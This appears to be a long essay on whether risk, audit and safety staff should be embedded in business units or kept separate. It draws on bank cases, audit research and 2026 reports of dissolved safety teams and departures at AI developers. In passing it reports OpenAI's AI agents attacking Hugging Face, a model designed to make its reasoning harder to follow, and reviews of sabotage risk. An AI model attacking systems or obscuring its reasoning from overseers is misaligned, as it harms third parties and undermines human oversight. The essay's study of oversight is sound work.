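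In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk staff from the business units to the central risk organisation, and it planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Group risk officers now answer to the CRO. It is hard to tell whether this helped. Reported allegations of sales misconduct peaked at 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 and had fallen to 958 by the first quarter of 2016. The share of new accounts that customers funded rose from below 80% in 2012 to over 95% in 2016. Much of the improvement came while risk staff still answered to the business. The bank also abolished its sales goals in October 2016, which would probably have reduced misconduct whoever the risk staff answered to.

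### Penalties that shrank

In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, brought charges against Russ Anderson and two auditors, among others. In the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the acting head of the agency found that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the sales goals, failed to report obvious risks to her superiors and given examiners false or incomplete information. He fined her $10 million and banned her from banking.

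He also ruled against David Julian, the former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who directed audits of the Community Bank. The fines were $7 million and $1.5 million, according to Banking Dive. The OCC (2025) said at the time that McLinko had failed to maintain professional independence from the Community Bank. If that was right, he had grown too close to a unit that he audited but was not part of.

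None of these penalties stood. In April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000 while both were appealing (OCC, 2025). In October it settled with Russ Anderson, who admitted nothing. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) sets aside the decision against her, imposes no fine or ban, and states that it is not a ruling on the merits. If she joins another bank, she must show the order to its president or chief executive.

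No court ruled on whether she had failed in her job. Loughlin, the former CRO, had no power to direct her or Tolstedt, but he paid more than she did, settling for 1.25 million dollars, according to American Banker. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

### JPMorgan and Credit Suisse

JPMorgan Chase's investment office, which lost about 6 billion dollars in 2012, had its own chief risk officer. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The risk staff had the numbers they needed, but managers mostly disregarded the breaches or raised the limits, and nobody made the traders stop. The bank also adopted a new model that cut the office's measured risk by about half.

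Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, had risk staff both inside the business and apart from it. It lost about 5.5 billion dollars in 2021 when Archegos, a private investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, couldn't pay its debts. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, reported that July that the business's own risk team and a separate credit risk department were both monitoring Archegos and knew it was far over its limits. Neither forced Archegos to cut its positions or put up enough collateral in time.

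A case like Credit Suisse's is a reason for caution about blaming a scandal on embedding risk staff in business units. Separate staff can also defer to a profitable client, and two teams may each expect the other to act.

### A separate check on mortgages

The best evidence of how much a separate risk department achieves when it works comes from a large German bank, since cases of failure can't show this. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 home loan applications that the bank received between February 2008 and September 2011.

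The bank paid its loan officers for volume. Its risk managers earned a fixed salary, all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. A computer sorted each application using the borrower's rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Loan officers could approve "green" applications alone. "Yellow" applications also needed a risk manager's approval, and about 80% received it.

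Yellow applications were riskier to begin with, so comparing all green loans with all yellow ones would be unfair to the risk managers. Berg instead used regression discontinuity, comparing borrowers just on either side of the line between green and yellow. From May 2009, for loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value, borrowers rated 5 were green and those rated 6 were yellow. The two groups have nearly the same credit quality, though those rated 6 should default slightly more often.

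Within two years, 4.36% of loans to borrowers rated 5 defaulted, against 2.54% of loans to borrowers rated 6. Berg fitted a trend on each side of the cutoff between the two ratings to allow for the rise in risk from one rating to the next. He estimated that a risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Before May 2009, when both ratings were green, defaults didn't drop at the cutoff.

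Loan officers could distort the comparison by changing the figures in an application to turn it from yellow to green. The bank's system kept their first entries, so Berg could redo the calculation with the colour each application would originally have had. The reduction shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points in the version of the model he used for this test. He used the May 2009 rule change as a second test. For applications that switched from green to yellow, the odds of default fell by almost 60% relative to unaffected applications.

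Fewer defaults don't always mean more profit, because a bank can avoid all defaults by lending to nobody. Berg estimated that the applications risk managers rejected would have defaulted four times as often as those they approved. If 5% of all applications would have defaulted without a risk manager, the rates are 2.5% for the approved loans and 10% for the rejected ones. (The working paper prints 15%, but its own formula gives 10%.) The rejected loans would then have defaulted at about 5% a year. The bank expected to recover around 70% of a defaulted loan, so it would have lost about 1.5% of the rejected loans' value a year to earn a margin of about 1%. Rejecting them therefore saved the bank money, though less than the printed 15% would imply.

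Berg thinks the risk managers helped because of their incentives. Their involvement made as much difference for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones, which suggests that the risk managers didn't help just by knowing more. In slides for a 2014 conference, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The advocate rarely had to defeat a candidate, because the prospect of facing him discouraged people from proposing bad ones. In Landier and colleagues' model, the risk manager discourages the trader from proposing bad trades in the same way.

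DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, praised the conference version of Berg's paper but wanted to know more about what explained its result. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), kept the main finding that defaults fell by more than half.

The study compares a separate risk department with no risk manager at all, so it provides only limited evidence about embedding. A risk manager sitting in the branch might have done as well, or better if he had met the borrowers. Each risk manager in the study covered particular branches, so a loan officer always dealt with the same one, by email and telephone. Defaults still fell by more than half, which suggests that a long working relationship need not undermine a risk manager's checks if the two sides are paid differently and report to different bosses.

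### How risk managers gain influence

Many risk staff lack the veto that Berg's risk managers had over every yellow loan, so they have to persuade people. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied risk managers at two large British banks for several years and published *How do risk managers become influential?* in 2015. At one bank, the risk managers adapted their reports to what business managers needed, explained them in person, and came to influence a wide range of decisions. At the other, their tools became established but their influence stayed within a narrow technical area.

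Mikes found a similar contrast in earlier fieldwork. Some banks' risk functions kept to what they could measure and stayed separate from the business, while others relied more on judgement and gained a role in discussions of strategy.

This is good evidence that risk managers gain influence by working closely with the business, but not that they use that influence well. Business managers would also be glad to consult a risk manager who had adopted their views, and an observer in the meeting would see a respected adviser in both cases. Two banks are also too few to show whether the more influential risk managers made their bank safer.

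### Sitting with the business, answering to central risk

Wells Fargo's reform points to a middle arrangement, in which a risk officer works with the business but central risk hires, pays and appraises her. She keeps the access that Hall and colleagues thought valuable, and the head of the business no longer has the power over her that Tolstedt had over Russ Anderson.

The CRO learns of a problem from her only if she hears about it and then passes it on. The table uses invented percentages to show how these two steps combine.

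| Arrangement | Problems she hears about | Share of those she passes on | Problems the CRO learns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the business and answers to its head | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Works apart and answers to the CRO | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Works in the business and answers to the CRO | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| The same, but colleagues are careful what they say near her | 35% | 70% | 25% |
| The same, but after ten years she sees things their way | 70% | 35% | 25% |

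On these numbers, the middle arrangement finds nearly twice as many problems as a separate team, but it loses that whole advantage if colleagues stop confiding in her or if she comes to share their outlook. Moving her to another unit every three or four years would guard against her adopting their outlook, but she would lose some of the knowledge that makes her useful. It is harder to keep colleagues confiding in her, though it helps if she can settle small problems on the spot, so that they don't expect her to report every conversation to the CRO.

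The business can regain its power over her in less visible ways. The CRO rarely sees her at work, so he may rely on the head of lending's opinion of her. If the lending department pays for her post, its head can also complain that she is poor value. For the middle arrangement to work, central risk has to judge her on her written reviews and pay for her post out of its own budget.

The arrangement also depends on the CRO's judgment. Loughlin took sales pressure more seriously than most of his colleagues but still concluded in 2014 that the Community Bank was dealing with it. If Russ Anderson had reported to him, Loughlin might have had the true figures a year or two earlier. He would then have had to take them to a chief executive who thought dismissing 1% of the workforce every year was a good sign.

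Embedding risk staff probably matters more for AI than for mortgages. Berg's risk managers could judge a loan from an income statement and a property valuation. A reviewer outside an AI team can't easily tell from a test report which awkward results the testers left out as apparent errors. OpenAI said it dispersed one of its safety teams to bring the staff closer to the research. That is a serious reason, but whether it is enough depends on who appraises the dispersed staff.

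### Product risk reviews at Meta

Meta has gone further in moving risk decisions into its product teams. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and societal risks of new features. Until then, reviewers outside the product team had to approve a change before users received it. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire, usually gets an instant decision with a list of requirements, and confirms for itself that it has met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new or complicated ones.

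There is a reasonable case for automating most reviews. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 10,000 changes a year. Each reviews 500 and has less than half a working day for each one. If software handles 9,000 of the changes, each reviewer has only 50 and can spend more than four days on each. But this works only if the company keeps the reviewers, and in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, citing automation.

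The German bank also had a computer decide which cases needed human review, and some loan officers changed their entries to avoid it. Product managers who want to release a feature on time have much the same motive, and after a few months they will know which answers bring instant approval. The changed entries had little effect on the bank's results, but its forms asked for figures that somebody could check, such as income. A questionnaire about whether a feature might harm teenagers asks for the opinion of people who want to release it.

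Meta could copy the bank by keeping each team's first answers, and could have people who don't report to the product teams review a random sample of the instant approvals. If they reviewed 200 of the 9,000 automated decisions and 2% of all approvals were wrong, they would find about four wrong approvals, enough to show roughly how often the questionnaire fails.

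## Internal audit as a step towards management jobs

An internal auditor who hopes to join the lenders next year has a reason to please them now, even if she works across town. This differs from the gradual influence of working beside lenders, which may lead a risk officer to see things as they do.

Many companies encourage that hope. They recruit able people into internal audit, or move existing staff there briefly, and then promote them into management. Accounting researchers call such a department a management training ground. According to *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011), over half of companies with internal auditors do this.

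Suppose an auditor earns 70,000 euros a year and would earn 100,000 as a manager in the lending department. Over five years, the manager's job is worth an extra 150,000. If a harsh report on lending cuts her chance of getting it from 60% to 40%, the report costs her 30,000 on average, or about five months' salary. A bonus scheme that punished her this heavily would show up in the company's pay records. Here, the head of lending only has to choose another candidate, which he may have honest reasons to do.

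The threat to an internal auditor's independence is smaller if she could later work in any of ten departments, because offending one manager rules out only one of them, unless managers share their opinions of her. The threat is greatest when everybody knows in advance which department she will join.

### Her old department and her next one

An auditor who used to run payroll and now audits it is judging her own work, and she may defend a procedure because she designed it. An auditor who wants to move into payroll has no past work there to defend, but she could gain from writing a favorable report.

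Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Standard 2.2, auditors must not assess specific activities that they used to be responsible for. If an auditor gives a formal opinion on such an activity within 12 months of being responsible for it, the Institute presumes that she isn't objective. She may still advise on it if she discloses the connection beforehand. Wolters Kluwer (2024) traces this cooling-off rule to the Institute's 2017 standards.

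The presumption lapses after 12 months, which can be too soon. A manager might loosen the checks on business loans in December, move to internal audit in January and review those loans a little over a year later. Few of them would have had time to go bad, so she would be judging her own decision before anyone knew how it had turned out.

The requirements of Standard 2.2 set no waiting period before an auditor takes a job in a department they have audited. They only prohibit auditors from accepting favours that may impair their objectivity and from letting their own interests unduly influence them. A promised job might count as a favour, but an auditor who knows that the head of lending has a vacancy may be influenced by the prospect of a job without any promise.

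A company could write its own rule that auditors can't join a department they audited in the past year. An auditor who worked on three of ten departments could still join the other seven, but the chief audit executive couldn't join any of the ten, because she oversees all the audits.

Companies rotate CAEs too. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) describes programmes that put promising finance staff in the post for three to five years and then return them to finance. In a survey of 554 North American internal audit managers reported in the article, 37% said their CAE reported to the finance chief for administrative matters. If such a company also rotates the post, its CAE could report to the same finance chief she worked for before and will work for again afterwards.

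Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute, was troubled by these short, planned rotations. In *The risks, and potential rewards, of rotating chief audit executives* (Journal of Accountancy, 2018), he asked how objective CAEs could be if they were "fully dependent upon the people they audit for their next assignment". He also said plenty of CAEs had followed this path without difficulty.

Ambition can make an auditor too harsh as well as too lenient. Bonnie Hancock, who directed a risk management programme at North Carolina State University, warned in the same article that a new CAE might exaggerate a minor problem to impress the directors. She had seen this more often than CAEs losing interest as their rotation ended.

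### Weaker accounts and higher audit fees

Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairmen about how rotating staff through internal audit might affect a company's accounts. They then tested the ideas from the interviews on company data. Companies that rotated staff this way had significantly less reliable accounts than companies that didn't.

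Ambition is only one possible reason. Auditors who rotate also have less practice. A company with 30 auditors has to train 15 newcomers a year if each stays for two years, but only three if each stays for ten. Rapid turnover could therefore lead to worse accounts even if every auditor were fearless. Executives who care little about internal audit may also be more willing both to treat it as a training scheme and to tolerate poor accounts.

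Using company data, Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers. In an experiment to find out why, external auditors considered internal auditors at such companies less objective than others, but no less competent.

This suggests that the external auditors worried more about the internal auditors' ambition than their inexperience. But they were giving their impression of a department and could have been wrong about the people in it. As with the bonuses for chief internal auditors, outsiders' distrust can hurt a company whether or not its internal auditors deserve it.

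### Auditors who expect promotion

Experiments can separate the effects of ambition and inexperience by giving comparable auditors different career prospects. In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) asked 74 internal auditors about a company whose management wanted to recognise revenue aggressively, recording sales income earlier or more generously than a cautious accountant would. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers than auditors at a company that did not use internal audit to train future managers.

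Rose and colleagues also tested whether giving the board more control over promoting internal auditors into senior management would protect their objectivity. More board control reduced it further. One possible explanation is that auditors who want directors to see them as future executives fear that a quarrel over revenue would make them look like obstacles. The result fits the earlier experiment in which auditors softened their assessments of fraud risk when they reported to the audit committee.

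Hoos and colleagues found that the reporting line changed risk assessments only where internal audit was a training ground for managers. The training ground also made auditors' final recommendations more favourable to the disputed investment, as management wanted. A company that combines a training ground with reporting to management therefore gives its auditors two reasons to favour management's position.

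Both samples were small, with about 20 people or fewer in each combination of conditions if the researchers divided the auditors evenly. The auditors had no real promotion at stake, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it would be in a company, although auditors there also have a professional reputation to lose. In both experiments, the prospect of a management job moved auditors towards management's position, which is better evidence about motive than the company data provide.

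### What managers gain

Auditors on their way to management may be better at getting problems fixed. In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 chief audit executives, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from such auditors than from others. Two experiments confirmed this, one with 147 executives averaging about 25 years of experience and the other with 47 people averaging about 13 years, recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

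The main reason was that managers believed these auditors had more natural ability. The managers may be right, since a company usually picks people it expects to promote. A CAE who comes from the business has similar advantages. Experts in the Journal of Accountancy said she knows the company's strategy and culture, and her credibility helps her push through improvements.

Managers' willingness to follow auditors' advice is useful only if the advice is good. Suppose a team of career auditors and a team of future managers each find 50 routine faults in a year, such as missing signatures, and five serious ones that would embarrass a senior executive. Both teams report all the routine faults. Managers fix 30 of them for the career auditors and 40 for the future managers, whom they expect to have as colleagues. The career auditors report four of the serious faults and the future managers report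 two. In this invented example, using audit as a training ground gets ten more routine faults fixed but leaves two more serious ones unreported. It is a net benefit only if a serious fault is less than five times as harmful as a routine one.

At a bank or an AI developer, a serious fault could cost a thousand times as much. Internal audit exists largely to report such faults to the board, because managers already have reasons to fix the routine ones.

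Career auditors aren't necessarily better than auditors who expect to move into management, though. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, stress that independence and competence matter jointly. If a company's ablest people won't spend their whole careers in internal audit, a team of career auditors might report every serious fault it finds but find only one in five.

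### Controls with evidence behind them

A company that wants to keep its training ground can try to limit the damage. The table sets out what supports the main controls.

| Control | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Consistent leadership or supervision of internal audit | Christ and colleagues found less harm to the accounts |
| Oversight by the audit committee | Christ and colleagues found less harm to the accounts |
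| Oversight and direction by management | Christ and colleagues found less harm to the accounts |
| Reporting to the audit committee instead of management | Hoos and colleagues found risk assessments less in line with management's wishes, but more favourable recommendations |
| Board control over promotions | Rose and colleagues found that it made auditors less objective |
| A 12-month wait before auditing a former department | Professional standard |
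| No return to the former department, and at least five years in the CAE post | Advice from Chambers |
| No fixed end date for the CAE | Advice in the Journal of Accountancy |

The second and fifth rows seem to conflict, but both could hold if the committee helps by reading the auditors' work closely and does harm by deciding their careers. Neither study tested that explanation. It is also odd that direction by management reduces the damage, since management's influence is the problem. Managers may be correcting inexperienced auditors' mistakes, in which case their direction would do nothing about auditors' ambition to move into management.

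Consistent leadership is the most convincing control because it helps with both problems. A head of audit who has done the job for ten years and wants no other can teach newcomers and ask why a finding in the draft is missing from the final report. A company that rotates its whole audit department, including the head, loses this control.

The advice in the last two rows is sensible but has drawbacks. A CAE who came from finance and can't return there no longer needs to please the finance chief, but she now needs a job from another executive she audits. Without a fixed end date, she has no final year in which to ease off, but she may have to stay on good terms with possible employers throughout. Five years in the post at least gives her time to learn the work.

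Auditing more often isn't a simple substitute for these controls. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* reports an experiment in which people judged how likely managers were to be manipulating earnings. The effect of more frequent auditing on their judgments depended on whether internal audit was a training ground for future managers.

### AI developers

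The threat could be worse at an AI developer, because most people able to audit its tests for dangerous abilities could also do research there. A researcher who spent a year in internal audit would probably want to go back, and the head of research would decide whether she could.

Few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett suggests two ways to staff an internal audit team. The developer can hire professional auditors and train them in AI, or take experts in AI governance and train them in auditing. He recommends a mix. Professional auditors are less likely to be hoping for a job under the head of research, but they are also less likely to notice a badly designed test.

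The cooling-off rule is hard to apply in such a small group. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may end up checking controls they recently helped design, unless the company makes them wait. If 20 people at a developer understand its tests and 14 of them have worked on the tests in the past year, a one-year wait leaves only six who can audit them. Gomez and colleagues also report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so someone who stays away for a year misses about three.

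Schuett mentions a team of researchers at Anthropic whose job is to show how the company's alignment strategies (its methods for making models behave as intended) could fail. Its members may well move on to other research teams there. But unlike internal auditors, who usually can't publish their work, researchers can also build a reputation by publishing a striking failure, which gives them a career reason to look hard for one.

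The developer could instead bring in outside auditors. The table shows the three arrangements that Gomez and colleagues compare and the risk ratings they give, and adds a last column on where the auditors might hope to work next. In co-sourcing, an internal team runs the audits and outside specialists do part of the work.

| Arrangement | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to information security | Possible next employer |
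|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | The developer's research or product teams |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | The developer, or another client |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Another client, or the developer |

Outside auditors also have reasons to be lenient. Their firm may want to sell the developer consulting or software, and one of its specialists may want a job with the developer. Schuett recommends external auditors and independent testers as a complement to internal audit, because executives can capture an internal team informally.

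A developer can also weaken an audit by limiting what the auditors see. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether staff follow it. To check that, they need interviews and incident records, and to assess the models themselves, they need test results and logs. Some of this material would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a developer often has a good reason to withhold it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer is refusing for that reason or to hide something.

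AI companies can give auditors partial access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the internal reasoning of two models, but limited the rate and duration of its access. When METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own analysis of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence. An auditor with partial access should say that she can offer only limited assurance. An in-house auditor could see more, but she may also want to work for the people she is auditing.

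Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists, but that developers needn't start there. They cite the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and did most of the work in-house by 2024.

Under that arrangement, the CAE's career prospects matter most, because she chooses the specialists and decides what reaches the board. A developer could hire a career auditor who has no wish to do research, and agree at the start that she will never take another job in the company. She would depend on the specialists for technical judgement, so she should pick them herself instead of taking names from the head of research. She should also ask each specialist whether they have applied to work in research.

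## Dissolved safety teams and departing safety leads at AI companies

At the banks described earlier, executives sidelined risk officers by keeping them out of meetings, cutting their budgets, overruling their limits or replacing them with people from the business side. AI developers could do the same to their safety staff, but the evidence on whether they have is more limited and comes mostly from press reports, company statements and posts by former employees.

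Most of the evidence on dissolved safety teams and departing leads concerns OpenAI, whose staff often speak in public and whose reorganisations reporters follow closely. The table lists the safety teams that OpenAI has closed or rearranged.

| Team | Who led it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI readiness | Miles Brundage, until October 2024 | Partly to the chief economist |
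| Mission alignment | Joshua Achiam, September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke, 2024 to July 2026 | Saachi Jain, under the new head of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Dylan Scandinaro, October 2023 to July 2026 | Separate leaders for each type of risk, who report to Jain (OpenAI denies closing the team) |

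The safety teams that OpenAI closed had no veto over releases, because the chief executive or his delegate makes those decisions. Closing them could still affect who looked for dangers, what resources they had and whether their warnings reached anyone senior.

### Superalignment and AGI readiness

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. A safety team needs computing power to run experiments on large models, much as a bank's risk department needs staff.

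Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. The Verge quoted Leike's public criticism that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

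Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on the timetable. If it had spread the computing power evenly over four years, the team would have received about a fifth of it in its ten months, or 4% of what the company had secured. OpenAI could say that the rest was still to come. But because the promise had no schedule, the team had to ask for computing power whenever it needed some, in competition with people who had products to launch.

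Of the departures from OpenAI, Leike's is the clearest sign of sidelining, because he immediately said why he left and complained about a resource the company had publicly promised. He soon joined Anthropic, but to do similar research, which fits his account.

Brundage's team advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. He left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over some of the team's work, and that Brundage did not say what the other staff would do. The article also noted that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. After leaving, Brundage could publish more freely but no longer had inside information to draw on.

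Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left by August 2024. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate crucial. Departures on that scale could change a team's outlook even if everyone who stayed was sincere, as in the earlier example of sceptics who leave faster than their colleagues. But Kokotajlo had resigned over safety himself, and staff records would be better evidence than his count.

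### Safety teams under the head of research

OpenAI's preparedness team tests whether models have dangerous abilities. Its first head, Madry, moved to another research job in July 2024, and his successor, Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025. OpenAI then relied for months on its Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal. In February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, but he held the post for about five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). He now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

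OpenAI didn't have to dismiss any of the three to lose their experience, just as HBOS lost its risk directors to other posts.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left after this change. Chen argued in a staff memo, described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said he wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

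That is the usual argument for embedding, and it may be right. But the second line now reports to someone who also answers for research, which is first-line work. Glaese knows safety well and may defend it better than an outsider could. Her independence will matter most when a safety finding would delay a model that her own researchers want to finish.

Chen thanked Heidecke but didn't say whether the merger was why he left. Fortune (2026) reported that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He therefore wasn't reacting to the public scandal, though he may have known about problems the public didn't.

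In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Next Web, which admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article, pointed out that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree mainly about whether it still counts as a team.

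Splitting the work by subject could hide a danger that comes from a combination of abilities. If a model is fairly good at hacking, knows a fair amount of biology and can work alone for days, each leader might find the result in their own area acceptable, while someone who saw all three might not. Jain can put the results together, but she also runs the rest of safety.

The Next Web also gives an argument for embedding safety experts with the engineers instead, because a company can file warnings with a central team and then forget them.

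### Who left in 2026, and why

Achiam's mission alignment team was meant to promote OpenAI's goal that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company gave him the new title of chief futurist when it broke up the team. Giving him a grander title with no team could have been a way of sidelining him, but closing the team removed little oversight because its job wasn't to test models or review releases.

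Achiam left in July after almost nine years. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he said he had been thinking about leaving for some time and could work on AI safety outside a frontier developer. His explanation doesn't suggest a protest, although people who leave on good terms don't always give all their reasons.

Agarwal left the same month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by mid-August, after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's published reports about its models, left around the start of October. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls his reasons unclear, but a month earlier he had written of OpenAI, "I do not know whether we are changing fast enough."

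Besides Robinson, Mint names ten prominent departures in 2026. Only three of them, Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar, came from safety or ethics, and the others included the heads of revenue and marketing. Whether safety leaders left unusually often depends on how many there were. If OpenAI had 40 senior leaders and ten left, three of them from safety, then safety leaders left at a higher rate than the others only if there were fewer than 12 of them.

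| Senior leaders in safety | Share of them who left | Share of other leaders who left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 40 | 50% (3 of 6) | 21% (7 of 34) |
| 12 of 40 | 25% (3 of 12) | 25% (7 of 28) |

Something seems to be driving safety leaders out in the first case, whereas in the second they are leaving at the same rate as everyone else.

Competitors also hire safety staff. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Such moves weaken one company's safety work but may strengthen another's.

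An unnamed source told Axios that the departures from OpenAI cleared out underperforming leaders. Some of them may have been poor managers, but executives who wanted to get rid of a critic would probably say the same. There is no public record of how OpenAI assessed the leaders who left.

### Three researchers dismissed in October

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The investigation reportedly began after an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow.

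Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that the researchers had been raising concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control.

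OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that the researchers were not fired for raising safety concerns.

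Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni denied leaking any intellectual property.

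The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages look bad in a leak inquiry, but many people use them routinely. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism, which helps its case a little. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

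OpenAI has a good reason not to publish evidence about secret designs, but less reason to withhold the details from the people it accused, who already knew those designs. HBOS at least brought in an outside firm to examine Paul Moore's claims, although the firm was a poor choice. An investigator chosen by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could examine the messages in confidence and report whether they broke a rule that the company also enforces against staff who don't criticise it.

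Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious. Wang said staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. A researcher who isn't sure whether a conversation with METR is allowed now has a strong reason to avoid it. OpenAI has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and it can reduce this effect by writing down what staff may tell them.

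### Anthropic and Meta

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He warned in a letter to colleagues that "the world is in peril", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". His exit is much weaker evidence of sidelining than Leike's, because that remark could be a criticism of the company, of himself or of people in general, and he didn't specify why he was leaving.

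Anthropic's safety staff could also lose influence simply because the company is growing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 employees. A spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision. If a company has 150 safety-minded people among 500 staff and then hires 4,500 people who care mainly about other things, the safety-minded share falls from 30% to 3%, even if none of the original 150 has left or changed their mind. A public protest by former staff such as Jacob Coxon shows that some people think the culture has changed, but not how the company's safety decisions turn out.

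Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to the group building its generative AI products. The company said it would continue to invest in responsible AI. The transferred staff probably gained earlier access to new products, but they now worked for the people whose products they had been examining.

Public accounts from Google DeepMind and xAI are scarcer. That may mean fewer teams were closed there, or only that fewer people talked about it.

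### Releases and training that companies held back

AI companies sometimes slow development over safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, commits it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

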